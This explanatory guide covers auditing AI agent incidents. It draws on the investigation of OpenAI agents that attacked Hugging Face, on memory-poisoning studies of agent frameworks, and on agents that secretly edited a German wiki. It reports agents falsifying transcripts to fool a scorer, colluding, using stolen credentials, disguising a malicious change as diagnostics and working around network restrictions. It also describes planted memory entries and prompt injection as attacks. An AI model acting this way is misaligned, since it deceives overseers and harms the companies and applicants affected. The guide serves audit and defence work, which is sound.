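If the auditor checks 100 items and finds none missing, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 3 per cent of the activity is missing. If any of the items are missing, the auditor needs the full binomial formula instead, which a spreadsheet or an online calculator can handle.

| Items sampled | Items not found | Largest missing share still plausible (95 per cent confidence) |
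|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 7 | 12.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

The two rows with missing items correspond to the investigators' results. In one, a single message in 100 had no author, which is compatible with up to 4.7 per cent of messages coming from agents outside the set. That supports "over 95 per cent", but "well over" goes slightly further than the sample alone supports. In the other, seven messages had no matching action, which is compatible with the transcripts holding as little as 87 per cent of the activity. The estimate of a bit over 90 per cent is reasonable, but the true share could be higher or lower.

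The test easily rules out a gap like the one in the earlier set, where most of the activity was missing, but it could miss a small group of agents that mattered a great deal. Suppose ten agents outside the set had each posted five messages. Those 50 messages would be less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 63,000 on the board that were not files, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 92 per cent of the time. Random sampling is therefore unsuitable for finding a rare and serious act, such as the theft of a signing key. The auditor should instead start from the stolen key and look for every record of its use.

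The result also applies only to the board. Agents that communicated elsewhere could not appear in the sample, and the investigators found some that passed files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication that went through its package server. The investigators thought this plausible but did not check it carefully. A coverage figure should therefore be accompanied by what it is a percentage of, the dates it covers and who estimated it.

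### Falsified entries, and how to check for them

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. These entries recorded a command or a result that differed from what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise once someone looked. In one case, an agent ran a harmless command that should have returned one word, but the transcript shows another.

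The true number of cases is probably somewhat higher than 96. The team found those cases with an AI classifier, a model instructed to label each passage, and it missed at least one transcript that they knew contained falsified entries. An earlier search for deception had also missed the tampering, and the team added a search specifically for tampering only on the third visit. At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts, and by looser criteria, around half did.

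In the cases the team saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. That is limited reassurance for an auditor, because a falsified log misleads everyone who reads it. The team looked for larger or subtler falsification and found none. They argue that agents that had moved from crude tests to perfect concealment would probably have left some intermediate attempts. This is sensible, but the team accepts that successful tampering might by its nature be invisible in a transcript.

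The copy of the message board may also have been altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator control of the systems that the package server ran on. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and never saw an attempt succeed, but they had no transcripts from 19 July, when deletion had become much easier. They think material changes are unlikely but do not rule them out.

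The remedy is to compare transcripts with records the agent could not alter. The investigators could only partly do this because they had no direct access to OpenAI's network or server logs. An auditor working for the affected company will often have better access to such logs.

The auditor first chooses the comparison records and has to check that the agent could not have changed them. This means listing the credentials the agent held or could have obtained before someone copied the records. Good candidates are logs held by a different organisation, such as a payment provider, a cloud company or the operator of the system the agent contacted. Hugging Face's platform logs would be suitable for the attack on its machines, at least for events before the agents gained administrator access there.

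The auditor then has to compare the records in both directions. For the refund agent, the auditor takes each refund in the transcripts and looks for it in the payment service's log, matching the order number, amount and time. If the transcript shows £30 and the payment service paid £900, the transcript is wrong at that point and the auditor should treat the rest of the run as suspect. The auditor also takes each refund in the payment log and looks for it in the transcripts, because the first check would miss any payment that the transcripts leave out. Such a payment may mean that a run is missing, that someone else used the key, or that the agent concealed the action.

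The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen the current time. They checked this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved, and it worked well in most cases. But an agent that can falsify results could also falsify a transcript entry showing the time on its own machine, so auditors should prefer a time stamped by the receiving system.

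Some actions, such as reading a file, leave no trace outside the agent's machine, so the transcript may be the only evidence. The auditor can still use it but should note that the finding rests on a single record that the agent was able to change. The reasoning text can help, because agents in this incident showed little interest in altering it and often described the tampering openly there.

### AI analysts

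Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. At one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read. The investigators had six days on site, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

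These analysts ran twelve searches of the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to alert a human or to delete messages. They rated the passages they found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. They did not have time to read much of the output of several searches, including the one on how agents organised themselves into teams.

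Some of the errors were simple. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt later described outputs from these analysts as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

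AI analysts' bias in favour of the agents under investigation is harder to catch. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had labelled the change as routine diagnostics. The AI analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that the label was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked by the team to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the agent had approval from the message board. That approval came from the other agents taking part in the attack. Wijk said the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous", according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished.

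The investigators also used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol as analysts, though other copies had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They noticed no analyst lying, but were not confident that they would have detected it. They also worried that reading transcripts full of collusion might make an analyst more likely to collude. There is no evidence that this happened, and ordinary carelessness explains the errors they describe. Still, an auditor cannot rule out lying or collusion by asking the same model to check its own work.

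Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available, and the arithmetic supports them. An auditor with thousands of pages of logs will face the same choice on a smaller scale. Several precautions would help, although the investigators did not test them as a set:

- Use a model from a different developer for at least part of the work. Confidentiality may prevent the company from sending logs to a competitor, but it can run an open-weight model on its own hardware, as Hugging Face did during the attack.
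- Place known examples in the logs before the search and count how many the model finds. If it finds 16 of 20 planted cases, its 96 real ones suggest a true total of around 120, provided that the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the real ones.
- Require a reference to the exact log entry for every claim, and have a person open the entry before the claim goes into a finding.
- Have a person read some passages chosen at random. Someone who reads only what the model has selected cannot discover what it left out.

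The final report should also identify which claims a person verified. The investigators did much of this by noting where they had relied on an AI summary and where an estimate was weak. These notes make the report slower to read, but readers who want to challenge a claim know where to begin.

### Reruns and the questions left open

The seven questions came mostly from a broader proposal that METR published on 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. It describes how to investigate an AI's propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, after an incident. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the most serious ones.

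Under the proposal, investigators would establish what the agents did and then look for the cause in the agents' training and circumstances. The investigators would run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough cases, METR also suggests ablation experiments, in which developers leave out part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and METR accepts that a narrower first report can give the public basic facts sooner.

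| Question in METR's proposal | What the investigation of the Hugging Face attack could do |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and with what instructions? | Answered from the transcripts |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Answered, with heavy use of AI analysts |
| Did agents work together? | Extensive evidence that they did |
| Did agents try to deceive people? | Only rare and weak evidence, from searches that could have missed stronger cases |
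| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Out of scope |
| Would the agents have done worse under other conditions? | Out of scope, and the main model was unavailable |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Out of scope |
| Would the planned repairs address the cause? | Out of scope |

The missing reruns weaken the conclusion that ExploitGym contributed to the misconduct. The investigators reasoned that an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted route, and that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The transcripts strongly support this, but unlike a rerun, they cannot show how the same agents would have behaved if every task had been solvable.

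Results vary from run to run, so an investigator who wants to measure a tendency runs the agent many times under the original conditions, then many more times with one condition changed. Suppose the refund agent, connected to a dummy payment service so that no money moves, receives the email with the planted text 60 times and overpays in 12 runs. With the planted text removed, it never overpays in 60 runs. By the rule of three, the plausible overpayment rate without the text is below about 5 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent observed with it, which is good evidence that the text made the difference. The investigator can then raise the order value to £5,000, or add a warning that the customer's account looks stolen, to find out whether the agent would do something worse.

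Reruns may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the model may act differently if it recognises a test, and the copied environment may lack whatever prompted the behaviour. They also require access to the model. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had broken into another company, but investigators could have continued to study these questions if they had been able to run an isolated copy under supervision. Reruns with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would not be an adequate substitute, since that model ran only a small minority of the agents.

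### Scope, independence and redactions

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, said that the investigation covered a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts", according to the same report in The Indian Express. He considers the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether the repairs work. Jackson and Ford object that the company that built the model chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejects secrecy as an excuse for limiting access, because outsiders can examine nuclear and aviation systems even though their operators also have intellectual property to protect.

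Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement as a valuable precedent. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still running, answered their questions and gave them more data when they showed that what they had was incomplete. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI also described the collaboration as an important precedent and said it would use it to improve support for future investigations.

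The defence is a convincing reason for accepting the terms. Without the visits, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why the agents acted, and nobody outside the company would have known about the gap in the first set of transcripts. But the defence doesn't answer Shlegeris, because a good study of one week cannot establish what happened in the next. Given the admission about judgement calls, the report's counts and quotations also deserve more confidence than its tone. According to Jackson and Ford, Cotra herself wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

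Redactions raise a similar problem, and the report's handling of them is a useful example. It opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The text usually marks where something was removed and gives a general reason. For instance, OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in a distinct kind of bracket. Readers can therefore tell an agent's own words from a paraphrase, though they can't recover the original wording.

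Later agreements have spelled out more of these rules. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions in areas such as customer data and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. This means a company can no longer make an awkward redaction without risking public criticism of it.

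In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. According to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI before publishing anything it learns from a conversation with staff and cannot establish independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Mother Jones criticised the same agreements because OpenAI can withhold information and choose which staff Apollo interviews. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Apollo's freedom to publish is less useful when OpenAI controls what Apollo learns.

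A redaction statement can't make up for missing the main evidence in a report. When METR published a separate study of Anthropic in November, it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind the study's conclusions about risk (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The disclosure helps readers see that they are relying on METR's judgement, but they still can't check the reasoning.

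An ordinary audit needs a statement of the same kind, even when the auditor works for the company. For the refund agent it could be this short:

> The shop chose the auditor and is paying a fixed fee. The audit covers refunds the agent made between 1 March and 30 April, but not the checkout system or the shop's decision to keep the agent running after the first complaint. The shop supplied all the conversation logs it still held for those dates. The auditor drew 300 refunds at random from the payment provider's records and found 297 of them in the logs, so the logs probably cover at least 97 per cent of refunds. The agent had no access to the payment provider's records. An AI model searched the logs for planted instructions, and the auditor read every passage this report relies on. The shop asked the auditor to remove customers' names and removed nothing else.

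The sentence about the shop's decision to keep the agent running is the one a manager is most likely to want deleted. The auditor should keep it, because without it a reader could assume the audit examined the decision and found nothing wrong.

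## A test of three agent frameworks: who may write to memory and what memory may authorise

After a restart, an agent will usually read the same stored notes as before. The auditor therefore has to find out what entries its memory contains, where each one came from and what each one permits the agent to do. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the three frameworks it examined, the ready-made software from which developers build agents, checked memory entries by default. In the paper's simulation, one false entry made a benefits agent keep refusing eligible applicants from one region.

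### How a stored note can pass for an instruction

An agent's memory software has to choose which stored notes to include in the prompt. Many systems convert each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a new message arrives, the software converts it too and inserts the few closest notes into the prompt. The model then receives the system prompt, the old notes and the new message as one stretch of text.

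Nothing in that text forces the model to treat a note as information rather than an order. The note "Refunds for this customer need no approval" reads the same whether a manager or the customer supplied it. The software can label a note with its source, but the model might not act on the label.

With retrieval by similarity, a malicious entry can also sit unused for months until someone sends a message that resembles it. The session in which it was planted may therefore look harmless and may fall outside the period under audit. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar compares a malicious memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session, and advises companies to log memory writes as security events.

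### Writers, origins and permitted actions

Memory authority covers who may write an entry and what that entry may justify. Provenance, the record of where an entry came from, connects the two, because a system can't limit what a customer's claim may authorise if it has lost track of which entries came from customers.

The auditor should list every route by which outside text can end up in a memory entry. The common answer that only the agent can write to memory is not enough, because others can write to it indirectly. The online shop's customers can do so through what they tell the refund agent, and web pages, incoming emails and other agents may have the same access.

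Recording the writer's name is not enough either. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes that each entry record its writer, a fingerprint of the source material, the time, a trust level and the earlier entries that influenced it. The earlier entries matter because an agent may summarise a malicious email in a note of its own. A digital signature would then correctly identify the agent as the writer, without showing that the content came from the email. In a deliberately vulnerable setup with six simulated banking tasks, the attack succeeded in all six both with no defence and with signatures alone. It succeeded in none when the system also traced each entry's ancestry and blocked sensitive actions that relied on outside material. However, the system partly estimates this ancestry, and the estimated link can weaken with each round of summarising.

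For the permitted actions, *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a simple rule: a derived entry gets no more authority than the least authoritative source behind it. The system then compares that authority with the risk of the action, so that an entry good enough for looking something up may not be good enough for a purchase. Only records kept by the platform count. Writing "confirmed by the user" inside a note changes nothing. At the shop, the rule might work like this:

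| Entry | Who wrote it | Where it came from | What it may justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer prefers email | Agent | The customer's chat | Choosing email |
| Customer qualifies for refunds of any size | Agent | The customer's chat | Asking staff to check |
| Refunds over £50 need a manager | Manager | The shop's staff system | Holding a refund for approval |
| Trusted customer, refund promptly | Agent | A summary of the second entry | Asking staff to check |

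The last entry is the one most likely to slip through, since it names no amount and the agent wrote it.

Using origin only to rank entries is a weaker measure. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports a test in which the software gave entries from untrusted channels a lower score during retrieval. The result was statistically indistinguishable from no defence (p = 0.80). A low-ranked entry can still reach the model, and the ranking does not then limit what the agent may do with it.

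Few systems record enough for an auditor to answer all of these questions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and concluded that most memory systems explicitly store only an entry's content. The survey treats authority, provenance and recoverability (whether someone can undo an entry's effects) as separate properties. Only 27 of the works offered any form of rollback.

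### How the three frameworks scored

Hossain and colleagues drew up six containment principles and checked LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK against them, using documentation, source code and published security studies. They scored each protection as on by default, available only through explicit configuration, or absent. No framework had any of the six on by default.

| Principle | What it requires | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
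|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of reasoning and execution | A policy check between the agent's plan and any action | Configurable | Absent | Configurable |
| Capability scoping | Limits for each session on tools, parameters, rates and duration | Configurable | Absent | Configurable |
| Memory integrity | A check on every write to long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Validation between layers | Checks wherever data passes from one stage of the agent to another | Configurable | Absent | Configurable |
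| Authenticated communication | Verifiable credentials on messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Configurable |
| Runtime monitoring | Detection of unusual behaviour, followed by containment | Configurable | Configurable | Configurable |

Two raters scored all 18 combinations, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so they applied the scale consistently, but some scores are still debatable. The OpenAI SDK gets "configurable" for authenticated communication even though, according to the paper's note, it has no cryptographic verification. LangChain gets "absent" with a very similar note.

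The reason given for the OpenAI SDK's memory score is that the SDK has no native memory layer, so the score reflects a missing component as well as a missing check. *Agentic AI Frameworks* (2025), an earlier comparison, reports that the same SDK has memory based on conversation sessions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a record of data lineage and enforcement at the level of individual actions among the things that anyone building on this SDK must add. An auditor should therefore record the framework's version, the memory component in use and any checks the deployer added, and treat the published score only as a hint about where to look.

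### The simulated benefits agent

Hossain and colleagues tested whether the missing memory check mattered by building a LangChain agent that approves or denies welfare claims. They generated 250 synthetic claims, 50 from each of five regions. Under the first rule, applicants qualified if their income was below $40,000 and their household had more than two people.

Each run covered 40 claims. At the 11th, the researchers added one false memory entry, worded as a policy against low-income applicants from Region B. They ran the small open model Qwen-2.5 3B with three random seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices). The false entry lowered the model's accuracy from 100 to 65 per cent with seed 42, from 75 to 52.5 per cent with seed 7 and from 97.5 to 50 per cent with seed 123.

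The researchers then tested four commercial models, using only seed 42. Two of them worked under a stricter rule with five conditions covering income, household size, a dependent child, earlier benefits and length of residence. Those runs had 80 claims each.

| Model | Rule | Accuracy without the false entry | Accuracy with it | Accuracy with the memory check on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 3B (mean of three seeds) | Two conditions | 90.8% | 55.8% | 96.7% |
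| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two conditions | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Two conditions | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Five conditions | 100% | 92.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Five conditions | 92.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

With every model, the false entry changed all the targeted decisions that came after it. Qwen wrongly denied an average of 88.9 per cent of eligible Region B applicants over its three runs. The figure is below 100 per cent presumably because it includes people whose claims came before the entry or fell outside its terms. Under the five-condition rule, the wrongful denial rate in Region B rose from zero to 75 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 25 to 87.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The paper's headline figure of a 3.5-fold increase comes from the GPT-4o-mini result.

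The hostile entry targeted Region B, but Qwen, the small model, must have started to get other applicants' claims wrong too. Region B supplied only a fifth of the claims, so errors confined to it could hardly have lowered accuracy by 35 points. An auditor who finds a hostile entry aimed at one group should therefore also test decisions about everyone else.

The researchers added a memory check that examines each entry's recorded source and format, looks for certain suspicious patterns of wording, and rejects entries that fail. It prevented all the targeted changes except with GPT-4o-mini, where about one in six still occurred. In the Qwen runs, the check took about 0.016 milliseconds per write. A separate policy gate blocked all 100 attempts to misuse the agent's tools, all of which had succeeded without it.

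### How an average hides harm to one group

Suppose an agency handles 1,000 claims, all correctly, and 100 of them come from one group. A false memory entry then makes 89 per cent of that group's decisions wrong:

wrong decisions = 100 × 0.89 = 89
overall accuracy = (1,000 − 89) / 1,000 = 91.1%

Overall accuracy has fallen by only about 9 points, although nearly everyone in the group has received a wrong decision. Someone who sees only the overall figure may attribute the fall to a model update or a run of difficult claims. Harm to a smaller group is even harder to see in the average. For a group making up 2 per cent of claims, the same failure lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. If the agency checks 200 random decisions a month and its usual accuracy is 95 per cent, chance alone will often move the monthly figure by 2 or 3 points.

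Fewer errors on other claims can also hide the harm. The published rates for the five-condition rule are consistent with a sample containing eight eligible applicants from Region B. If that was the sample, GPT-4o-mini's wrongful denials in this group rose from two to seven, while its errors on all other claims fell from four to one. Its total errors therefore rose only from six to eight, and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The other errors may have fallen by chance, or because the false entry made the model stricter in general.

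How hard the harm is to detect thus depends on the case, and the paper's claims about this need some care. Hossain and colleagues call the corruption "invisible to standard monitoring" in the abstract on the ICML website, but "difficult to detect" in the version of 11 June, which their results support better. They also project about 8,900 wrongful denials a month for an agency that receives 50,000 applications a month, a fifth of them from the target group. At that share, overall accuracy would fall by nearly 18 points (0.2 × 0.889), which any agency that measured accuracy should notice.

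Many agencies could not promptly measure the rate of wrong denials, because a wrong denial goes unnoticed until someone reviews it. The denial rate itself is available at once, so the auditor can start by comparing it before and after a given date for each region, age band, language or type of claim. Checking many groups will produce false alarms, about two or three if there are 50 groups and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of them. The auditor should therefore check any flagged group against later decisions, and look in memory for an entry that mentions the group or arrived shortly before the change.

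### What the study leaves open

Hossain and colleagues chose the principles, built the agent, wrote the false entry and designed the check that stopped it. The check looks for the kind of wording the attack used, so its success is unsurprising, and they acknowledge that a reworded attack could get past it. They also offer a theorem that combining a policy gate with memory checks prevents lasting violations from a single malicious write. But the proof assumes the memory check rejects every such write, which is the hard part in practice.

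The samples are small. The 3.5-fold increase is probably a change from two people to seven, with one model and one seed. The direction of the effect is convincing because it appears with all five models, but the 88.9 per cent figure does not predict what would happen at a real agency.

LangChain was the only framework the researchers ran, and their agent used an old class from it, ConversationBufferMemory. LangChain's *buffer* reference page marks this class as deprecated and labels the class beneath it "DO NOT USE THIS ABSTRACTION FOR NEW CODE". LangChain's *How to migrate to LangGraph memory* recommends LangGraph persistence instead from version 0.3 onwards. Older products may still contain the deprecated class, but the test provides little evidence about new ones.

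The old class also keeps the whole conversation without further processing, according to LangChain's *ConversationBufferMemory* page, so the false entry could remain in the model's context for every later claim. In a system that retrieves by similarity, the entry would reach the model only if it ranked among the closest matches. The study shows that models act on a false entry once it is in their context, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

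The paper reports no reply from the makers of the three frameworks. LangChain's deprecation notices are the nearest thing to one, and they would support the objection that the experiment tested something the company already advises against. The makers could also argue that a framework is a set of parts, and that a benefits agency would add its own access controls, approvals and appeals. That is a fair reason not to treat the scores as a verdict on finished products, but it is a weaker defence of the defaults, because a team that doesn't know it needs a memory check will not add one. An auditor should therefore ask the deployer for evidence of the check, such as a log of rejected writes. The researchers' own check would not produce such a log, because it drops rejected entries silently.

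In the study, the false entry was also stopped before it reached memory. An auditor usually arrives after the agent has stored a false entry, used it for weeks and written other things because of it.

### Checking memory after an incident

The auditor first stops new writes and then copies the store, including summaries, search indexes and any record of which entries the software retrieved for each decision. If the agent also kept notes on outside pages, such as a shared wiki, the auditor has to save those separately. All the analysis should use the same unchanged copy. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding harmful entries after an incident. The method deletes nothing until it has ranked every suspect entry, because an early deletion would change the results for entries tested later.

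The auditor next lists all memory entries, sorted by writer and date, with the source of each. The auditor marks entries with no recorded source as "unknown", and these should have no more authority than text from outside. Sorting by session also helps, since one hostile conversation may have produced several entries. If each entry records its session, the auditor can set aside everything from a compromised session at once, as *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests.

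The auditor then compares the list with an older copy of the store and marks any additions, changes and deletions. The copy must predate the first suspect entry, which may be much earlier than the first complaint. If the benefits agency received its first complaint on 20 May but the false policy dates from 2 April, a backup from 1 May already contains that policy.

A suspicious memory entry may not have influenced the decisions under review, so the auditor reruns them many times with and without the entry, as with the planted email in the refund agent's case. Removing an unrelated entry of similar length is a useful control, because changing any part of a model's prompt can change its answer.

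Removing entries one at a time can miss a false policy that two entries support, because removing either one may change nothing. Tan and colleagues therefore combine reruns with a search for entries that contradict their neighbours. In their question-answering test, planted memories made up 20 per cent of the store, and GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 70 per cent of the targeted questions. Deleting the top suspects from reruns alone reduced this to 32 per cent. The combined method reduced it to zero, while deleting the same number of entries at random resulted in 74 per cent.

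The method failed abruptly when the planted entries became more common. When they made up 25 per cent of the store, the attack still worked on 40 to 70 per cent of the questions after the clean-up, depending on the model. In a simulated shopping task, the method worked when 15 per cent of entries were bad and failed at 24 per cent. Tan and colleagues explain that the false entries had begun to support each other and no longer looked unusual. They suggest restoring an earlier state or cleaning the whole store in such cases. These thresholds come from one type of attack, and an auditor won't know the true share of bad entries in advance. The auditor can instead check whether the harmful decisions stop after the removal. If they continue, the agency should restore the copy from before the first suspect entry and add back only the later entries whose source it can confirm.

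The results also depend on knowing which entries the agent saw. If the software did not log this, the auditor can repeat the retrieval on the saved copy, provided the search settings have not changed. LangGraph saves checkpoints that allow such a replay, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

Removing the false entry leaves in place whatever the agent derived from it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a secret code, let the system write a summary of its records and then deleted the original record. A single direct question still recovered the code in 68 per cent of 200 cases, and in 64 per cent of a second set of 200. Matched agents that had not received the code never produced it. In another experiment, the complete code was no longer in memory, but its parts survived in separate entries, and three models reassembled it in 62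 to 99 per cent of cases. Searching the store for the exact words of a false entry can therefore miss information derived from it.

Saleh and colleagues reduced the recovery to zero by removing every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilding it from the remaining sources. This worked because their test system kept a complete list of what each summary came from, which a real system may not have. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that the sources cited for an entry may cover only part of the history behind it. When the list is incomplete, the auditor can instead treat everything the agent wrote after it first retrieved the false entry as suspect until someone has checked it.

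For the benefits agent, that includes the record of its own denials. An agent that reads 30 past denials for Region B may keep denying similar claims after the false policy is removed, because the old decisions look like precedent. The auditor should remove or correct those records as well, then rerun a sample of claims from the region to see whether the denials stop. Cleaning memory does not reverse denials already issued, so the auditor also needs to give the agency a list of every decision that changed in the reruns, for a person to reopen.

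## The German wiki: listing everything the agents wrote

The benefits agent's false note was in a store that its operator controlled, but in May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents kept shared notes on a stranger's website. The site was DseWiki, an almost unused German-language wiki (a site that visitors can edit) for programmers. Outside researchers from a group called the Nightingale Collective found the notes in late August, before OpenAI had publicly mentioned them. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The researchers published their own account and data the same day in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

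### What the agents were doing

The agents had to look up facts online, such as US tobacco use in 1990, in several timed rounds. An agent might have almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then 65 seconds for the next. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that knew what was coming could prepare during the break. The agents were allowed to read the internet but not to write to it.

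The agents tried to edit another wiki on 11 May, but their first successful edits were on DseWiki on 24 May. They began by posting lists of useful links. On 16 June they began writing to each other in large numbers, and over the next week they made about 13,000 edits, an average of 77 an hour. They pooled answers and stored parts of a public dataset on US higher education. One agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it. The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. During the same weeks, other OpenAI agents were using the company's internal package server as a message board.

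Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the task as probably a test of hacking ability. That does not fit the questions the researchers found, such as those asking for tobacco statistics, which can be looked up without hacking. The difference matters because companies can explain misconduct in a hacking test by saying that they had asked the agents to hack.

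Published counts of the edits vary. According to collusion.wiki, agents left about 18,000 posts on the public internet and made about 17,000 edits on DseWiki, but *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (The Indian Express, 2026) places all 18,000 posts on DseWiki. Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits, and *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 13,400 posts. The activity lasted 40 days on DseWiki, or just over seven weeks counting from the attempt on the other wiki.

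None of these counts is complete. DseWiki saves every edit over 64 characters but not necessarily shorter ones, and a few deleted pages can't be recovered. An auditor should say what each count includes (posts, edits or pages), which sites and dates it covers, and what the site may not have saved.

### How a read-only permission can allow changes

Most requests from web browsers are either GET requests, which ask a server for a page, or POST requests, which submit something, such as a completed form. By convention, GET requests change nothing, but a site's software can break that convention. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that the software behind DseWiki is more than 20 years old and accepts edits through either kind of request. He infers that OpenAI had assumed GET requests could not change anything.

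The same thing happens on much newer sites. A one-click "unsubscribe" link in an email sends a GET request, and the sender's server may take the reader off the mailing list at once. Suppose the online shop's refund agent is allowed to open links in customers' emails but not to fill in forms. A customer forwards a courier's message with a link that books a collection as soon as someone opens it. The agent opens the link to see what it is, and so books a collection without filling in a form.

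DseWiki publicly logs the internet addresses of its visitors, even those who only read, and the researchers used that log to work out who had been reading the agents' pages. Heavy reading can also do damage. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, published the results of its own investigation in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). The foundation believes that OpenAI's agents crawled millions of its pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its data services, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. OpenAI is reviewing the activity with the foundation and has not verified the link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

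The auditor therefore has to test what a permission lets the agent do, whatever its name in the settings. One way is to set up private copies of the kinds of software the agent can reach, including old ones, and save their state. The auditor then sends every kind of request the permission allows and checks whether the state has changed. If it has, the agent has write access to that system, and the auditor should state this in the finding.

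Nobody can test the whole web like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that restricting an agent to GET requests, as some people had proposed, does not make it safe. An operator that needs a firm guarantee has to limit the agent to tested sites or give it a saved copy of the pages it needs. A saved copy would probably have been enough for questions about old statistics, but it would be a poor test of how well an agent searches the live web.

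### Agents, operator and model

Attributing the edits from outside requires three separate claims: that agents made them, that one company operated the agents, and that the agents all used the same model. The wiki provides very different amounts of evidence for each.

The first claim is close to certain for most of the edits. They came faster than people could have written them, concentrated on the narrow technical questions typical of AI evaluations, and carried signatures that identified the writers as agents. But the researchers' dataset contains the edits they believe came from agents, so a few may be misclassified.

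The evidence that OpenAI operated the agents was circumstantial at first.

| Evidence | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About half the agents had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" | The agents associated themselves with OpenAI | Anyone can choose a name |
| 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure | The operator rented computers there, as OpenAI does | Azure has many other customers |
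| ChatGPT's page-fetching tool usually read a page within minutes of an edit | OpenAI's models were reading the pages | OpenAI's customers use those models too |
| More than 3,700 agent names appeared over six weeks, on tasks the researchers could not find in public | The operator had a large budget and private tests | Another company could have both |
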